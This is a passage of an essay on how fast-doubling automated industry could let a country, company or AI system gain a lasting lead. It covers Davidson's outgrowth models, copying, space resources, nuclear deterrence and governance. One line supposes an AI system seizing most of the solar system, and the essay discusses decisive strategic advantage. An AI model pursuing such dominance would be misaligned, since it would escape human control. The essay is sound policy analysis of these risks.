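The objection is much weaker against projects that could noticeably lower the risk. Even without counting future lives, a programme that reduced the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people now alive.

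## What a head start is worth

Slow factories would barely reduce the number of lives the future could hold, but they could change who controls that future. Some forecasters think the first country, company or AI system to automate industry could outgrow its rivals, defeat them in war or claim most of the solar system. These forecasts depend far more on doubling time than forecasts of abundance or space settlement do.

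### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two economies of equal size both double every *T* years, but one starts *D* years before the other. Once the second has started, the first is larger by a factor of

2^(*D*/*T*)

and the factor then stays the same for as long as both keep growing. A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as large if economies double every year, 64 times as large if they double every month, and about 67 million times as large if they double every week.

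A country that wants to match all its rivals combined usually starts well behind them. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would have to triple its output, or complete 1.6 doublings, before anyone else started growing.

| Doubling time | Relative size with a six-month lead | Lead the United States would need to match everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.02 | 32 years |
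| 26 months | 1.2 | 3.4 years |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 19 months |
| 1 month | 64 | 7 weeks |
| 1 week | 67 million | 11 days |

A lead would be worth less at first. Binder's model gives 4.3 years for the first doubling of energy production, and at that rate a six-month lead would mean producing only about 8 percent more energy than the follower. The gap would widen as growth sped up, because production would grow by a larger percentage in the same six months.

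### Outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country might not even need a lead in time. He expects automated economies to grow faster as they get larger. In his simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

after time *t*, where *k* is a constant. The formula eventually gives an infinite size, which no real economy could reach, but it shows how strongly such growth favours whoever starts larger. If one country starts twice as large as another, the smaller has only doubled by the time the larger becomes infinite. If it starts eight times as large, as the United States is compared with Britain, the smaller has grown by only 14 percent.

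A country that outgrew the world in this way might gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Davidson finds this route interesting because the country wouldn't have to attack anyone.

The model leaves out trade. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already have that much. He thinks the United States could reach that share alone if leading in AI gave it as large an advantage as the Industrial Revolution gave Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold.

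No country can make everything it needs, however. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. Recovering would take 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months at one doubling a year or 11 days at one a week. But this assumes a country could rebuild its missing industries as fast as it expands the others, which is doubtful for industries as specialised as chip-making tools. Closure, the ability to make every part from raw materials, would help more than faster growth, because a country that had it would lose little by closing its borders.

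Davidson also considers a single company that has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before others catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion by the end of the nine months. If it doubled every year, the company would have $1.7 trillion, less than 1 percent of the world's capital.

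### Copying the leader

Davidson's biggest doubt is whether a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world could stop its rivals from copying its technology. Japan and China caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had invented. The leading country's own companies would also resist restrictions. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI firms could earn a great deal by directing German workers in German factories, for example, but the robots they built would then be in Germany. Davidson thinks a government could block this only with a large, coordinated effort. He suggests that an American-led bloc might do so by extending its export controls on AI chips, or that a small group might do so after a coup.

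Readers debated this under a forum copy of the essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. A critic who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027* replied that spies and engineers copy at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress, and rivals would finish copying a product long after it was obsolete.

Davidson answered that the rivals would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as inventing. The critic accepted this for rivals with AI of similar quality, but doubted that they would get it in time. Davidson expects improvements in AI software to level off eventually, after which latecomers would have AI about as good as the leader's. If industry still had years of growth ahead at that point, the latecomers could catch up. He agreed that the leader would win if it owned more than half of the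 world's useful physical capital by then, but he wasn't sure capital could double in under three months that early.

The dispute about copying is therefore partly about doubling times. If factories double slowly, followers have time to obtain good AI before the leader has built much with it, and firms with rare skills have a stronger bargaining position. Davidson's example is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the leader made a poor offer, ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. It would lose little by waiting if economies doubled every year, but if they doubled every week, there might be no runner-up worth dealing with.

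### When the Earth is full

A lead of 67 million to one couldn't happen on Earth, because it takes 26 doublings and covering all land with solar film allows only a little more than eight. A leader that doubled every week would reach that limit and stop growing after about two months, four months before the follower started. The follower could then catch up in two months if the leader left it alone.

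A country that grows very fast before others do has an enormous but temporary lead, unless it uses that lead to secure something lasting, such as other countries' territory or the resources of space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so an economy that collected the rest would be far larger than any that stayed there. Davidson argues that a country with 90 percent of world output could make its position permanent by claiming the same share of the solar system. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent could claim much more than that share.

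The value of a head start depends heavily on how fast industry in space could double. If a billion kilograms of machinery doubled every month, it would use up Mercury in about four years, ignoring heat limits that would slow the work considerably. A rival six months behind would have only a sixty-fourth as much machinery, so the leader would get 98 percent of the planet. With yearly doublings, using up Mercury would take 48 years, and the same six-month lead would get the leader 59 percent.

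This might tempt a weak country to put all its resources into space while stronger ones competed on Earth. But a group that could build self-copying factories in space could presumably build them on the ground too, and its rivals would probably respond, since they would know how much they would lose from a year's delay.

Control of rockets could matter before any of this. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying. They consider whether the country could then keep others out of space, and how rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Imperfect manufacturing would make the monopoly last longer, because as long as factories in space need chips from Earth, whoever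 controls the launches controls how fast those factories grow.

A head start is worth much less on a journey to another galaxy. A probe that leaves six months late but flies 1 percent faster catches up after about 50 years, on a trip that lasts millions. Even a century's head start disappears within about 10,000 years. A rival with better engines could therefore reach most galaxies first, unless the leader had prevented it from launching.

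### More output or better weapons

An automated economy could win wars by producing more weapons or by inventing better ones. Binder emphasises quantity, which does not require atomic precision. He argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity and that a fully automated state could outproduce its rivals in everything from artillery shells to drones. It would need no workers to make the weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so a small population would no longer be a handicap. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

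Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the other route in a January 2026 podcast. Forethought's summary suggests that twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year lead in technology, which would be enough for military dominance. The figure matches recent history, in which countries' output has doubled roughly every 30 years. But a larger economy isn't necessarily more advanced. In 1990 the American economy was nearly twice as large as Japan's, yet Japan was not 30 years behind in technology. A country that doubled its output by building more of the same factories, as in Binder's calculation, would have twice as many weapons, but they wouldn't be any better.

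Nuclear weapons limit what either route can achieve. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained why in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give up anything it cares about enough, because Russia could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. To remove it, an attacker would have to find and destroy every weapon at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build defences good enough to stop the remaining missiles.

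A first strike would have to be almost perfect to succeed. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, summarises their view that even one that was 95 percent effective would be a huge gamble. It would leave 75 warheads out of an arsenal of 1,500. Winter-Levy adds that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

Mass production might still weaken this kind of protection. Putting one underwater drone in every ten square kilometres of ocean would take 36 million drones, fewer than half the number of motor vehicles the world makes each year. Automated factories like today's could build that many. Finding submarines with them would be harder, because underwater drones run out of power quickly and can't communicate far without revealing themselves. Winter-Levy expects the other side to jam signals, deploy decoys and sabotage sensors near its own coast.

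Those countermeasures take time. A nuclear state has years to add decoys, submarines and warheads if a rival's industry doubles every year, but may have only weeks if it doubles every month. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could let one power disarm another. Better software could help find submarines or break into communications, and might do so before anyone had built many new factories.

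Winter-Levy raised the nuclear objection with Davidson, who agreed that his essay should have dealt with it but replied that a country so far ahead economically would eventually have the technology to remove a rival's second strike. He mentioned "1-month doubling nanobots", for which atomic precision would finally matter. The critic from the forum discussion thought there was more than a 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI could improve itself, design such machines and build them within three months, and Davidson agreed. That seems high for so short a period. If the work took twenty successive generations of tools, each would have to take less than five days.

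### Which governments would gain

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI but win the industrial race that follows. They might do so by reinvesting more of their output. Suppose a democracy automates first and reinvests half of its output, while an equally large dictatorship starts *D* years later and reinvests everything. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the dictatorship catches up *D* years after it starts, so a two-year lead in AI would be gone two years after the dictatorship automates.

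But democracies can also save a great deal when they feel threatened. At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent about 40 percent of its output on the war. High investment doesn't guarantee success either. The Soviet Union spent decades investing in heavy industry that used the money badly. AI managers might avoid such waste, but democracies could use them too.

In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, the economist Phil Trammell discusses the same question and why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. Many poor countries have grown by offering cheap labour, which would be worth little once robots did the work. If catch-up growth ended, early leads would last longer.

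Binder also worries about what happens inside countries. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can often ignore their people, and Binder fears that automation could put every government in that position. This could happen with ordinary factories at any doubling time, though slower growth would give citizens longer to secure their rights while the state still needed them.

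### Time to notice, bargain and correct mistakes

Slow manufacturing would make a dangerous build-up easier to catch. Suppose only one country is growing. To go from 10 percent larger than its rival to ten times as large, it needs 3.2 doublings. That takes more than three years if it doubles every year, but only 22 days if it doubles every week. Three years is long enough for other governments to spot the new factories by satellite and respond.

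If economies doubled only once a year, governments could also pause to fix problems without falling far behind. The loss from a pause follows the same formula as the gain from a head start. A country that halts growth for three months to investigate an accident, while its rivals carry on, loses 16 percent of its relative size if economies double every year, 88 percent if they double every month, and 99.99 percent if they double every week. Even with yearly doublings, a country that banned the robots outright would still fall behind.

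Bargaining over space would be easier for a similar reason. A country 1.4 times as strong as its rival still has a lot to gain from a deal, whereas one 64 times as strong may see no need for one. Countries still have much to negotiate, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids them to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory but leaves unclear who owns material mined there. A treaty that divided up the Sun's light would be worth far more than any that governments have signed, and they could agree on it most easily before they knew who would be ahead.

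Even if the economy doubles only once a year, governments may not have time to reach an agreement. They negotiated the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea for nine years, from 1973 to 1982, and it took another twelve to come into force. An economy that doubled every year would grow 512-fold in nine years, which is more than Earth has room for. But governments can move quickly when the great powers want an agreement and nobody yet has much to lose. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts of the Outer Space Treaty in June 1966 and signed the final version the following January.

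Slow factories wouldn't slow down software. In an interview with ECPS, a European centre that studies populism, Davidson warns that AI could compress decades of technological development into years, and that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at that speed (*Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*). MacAskill complained to 80,000 Hours that companies are trying to build AI as capable as people without any picture of a good society that includes both people and such AI. A few more years before the robots arrive would help only if people used the time to work out what that society should look like.

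Delay also has drawbacks. At 26 months per doubling, billions of people would have to wait at least seven years for the living standard of a wealthy American. Rivalry would also last longer. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. The newsletter Import AI sums up the answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. A state whose rival doubled every week would hardly have time to plan an attack. With yearly doublings, it would have several years to consider one while it could still win, but it would have less to fear from waiting.
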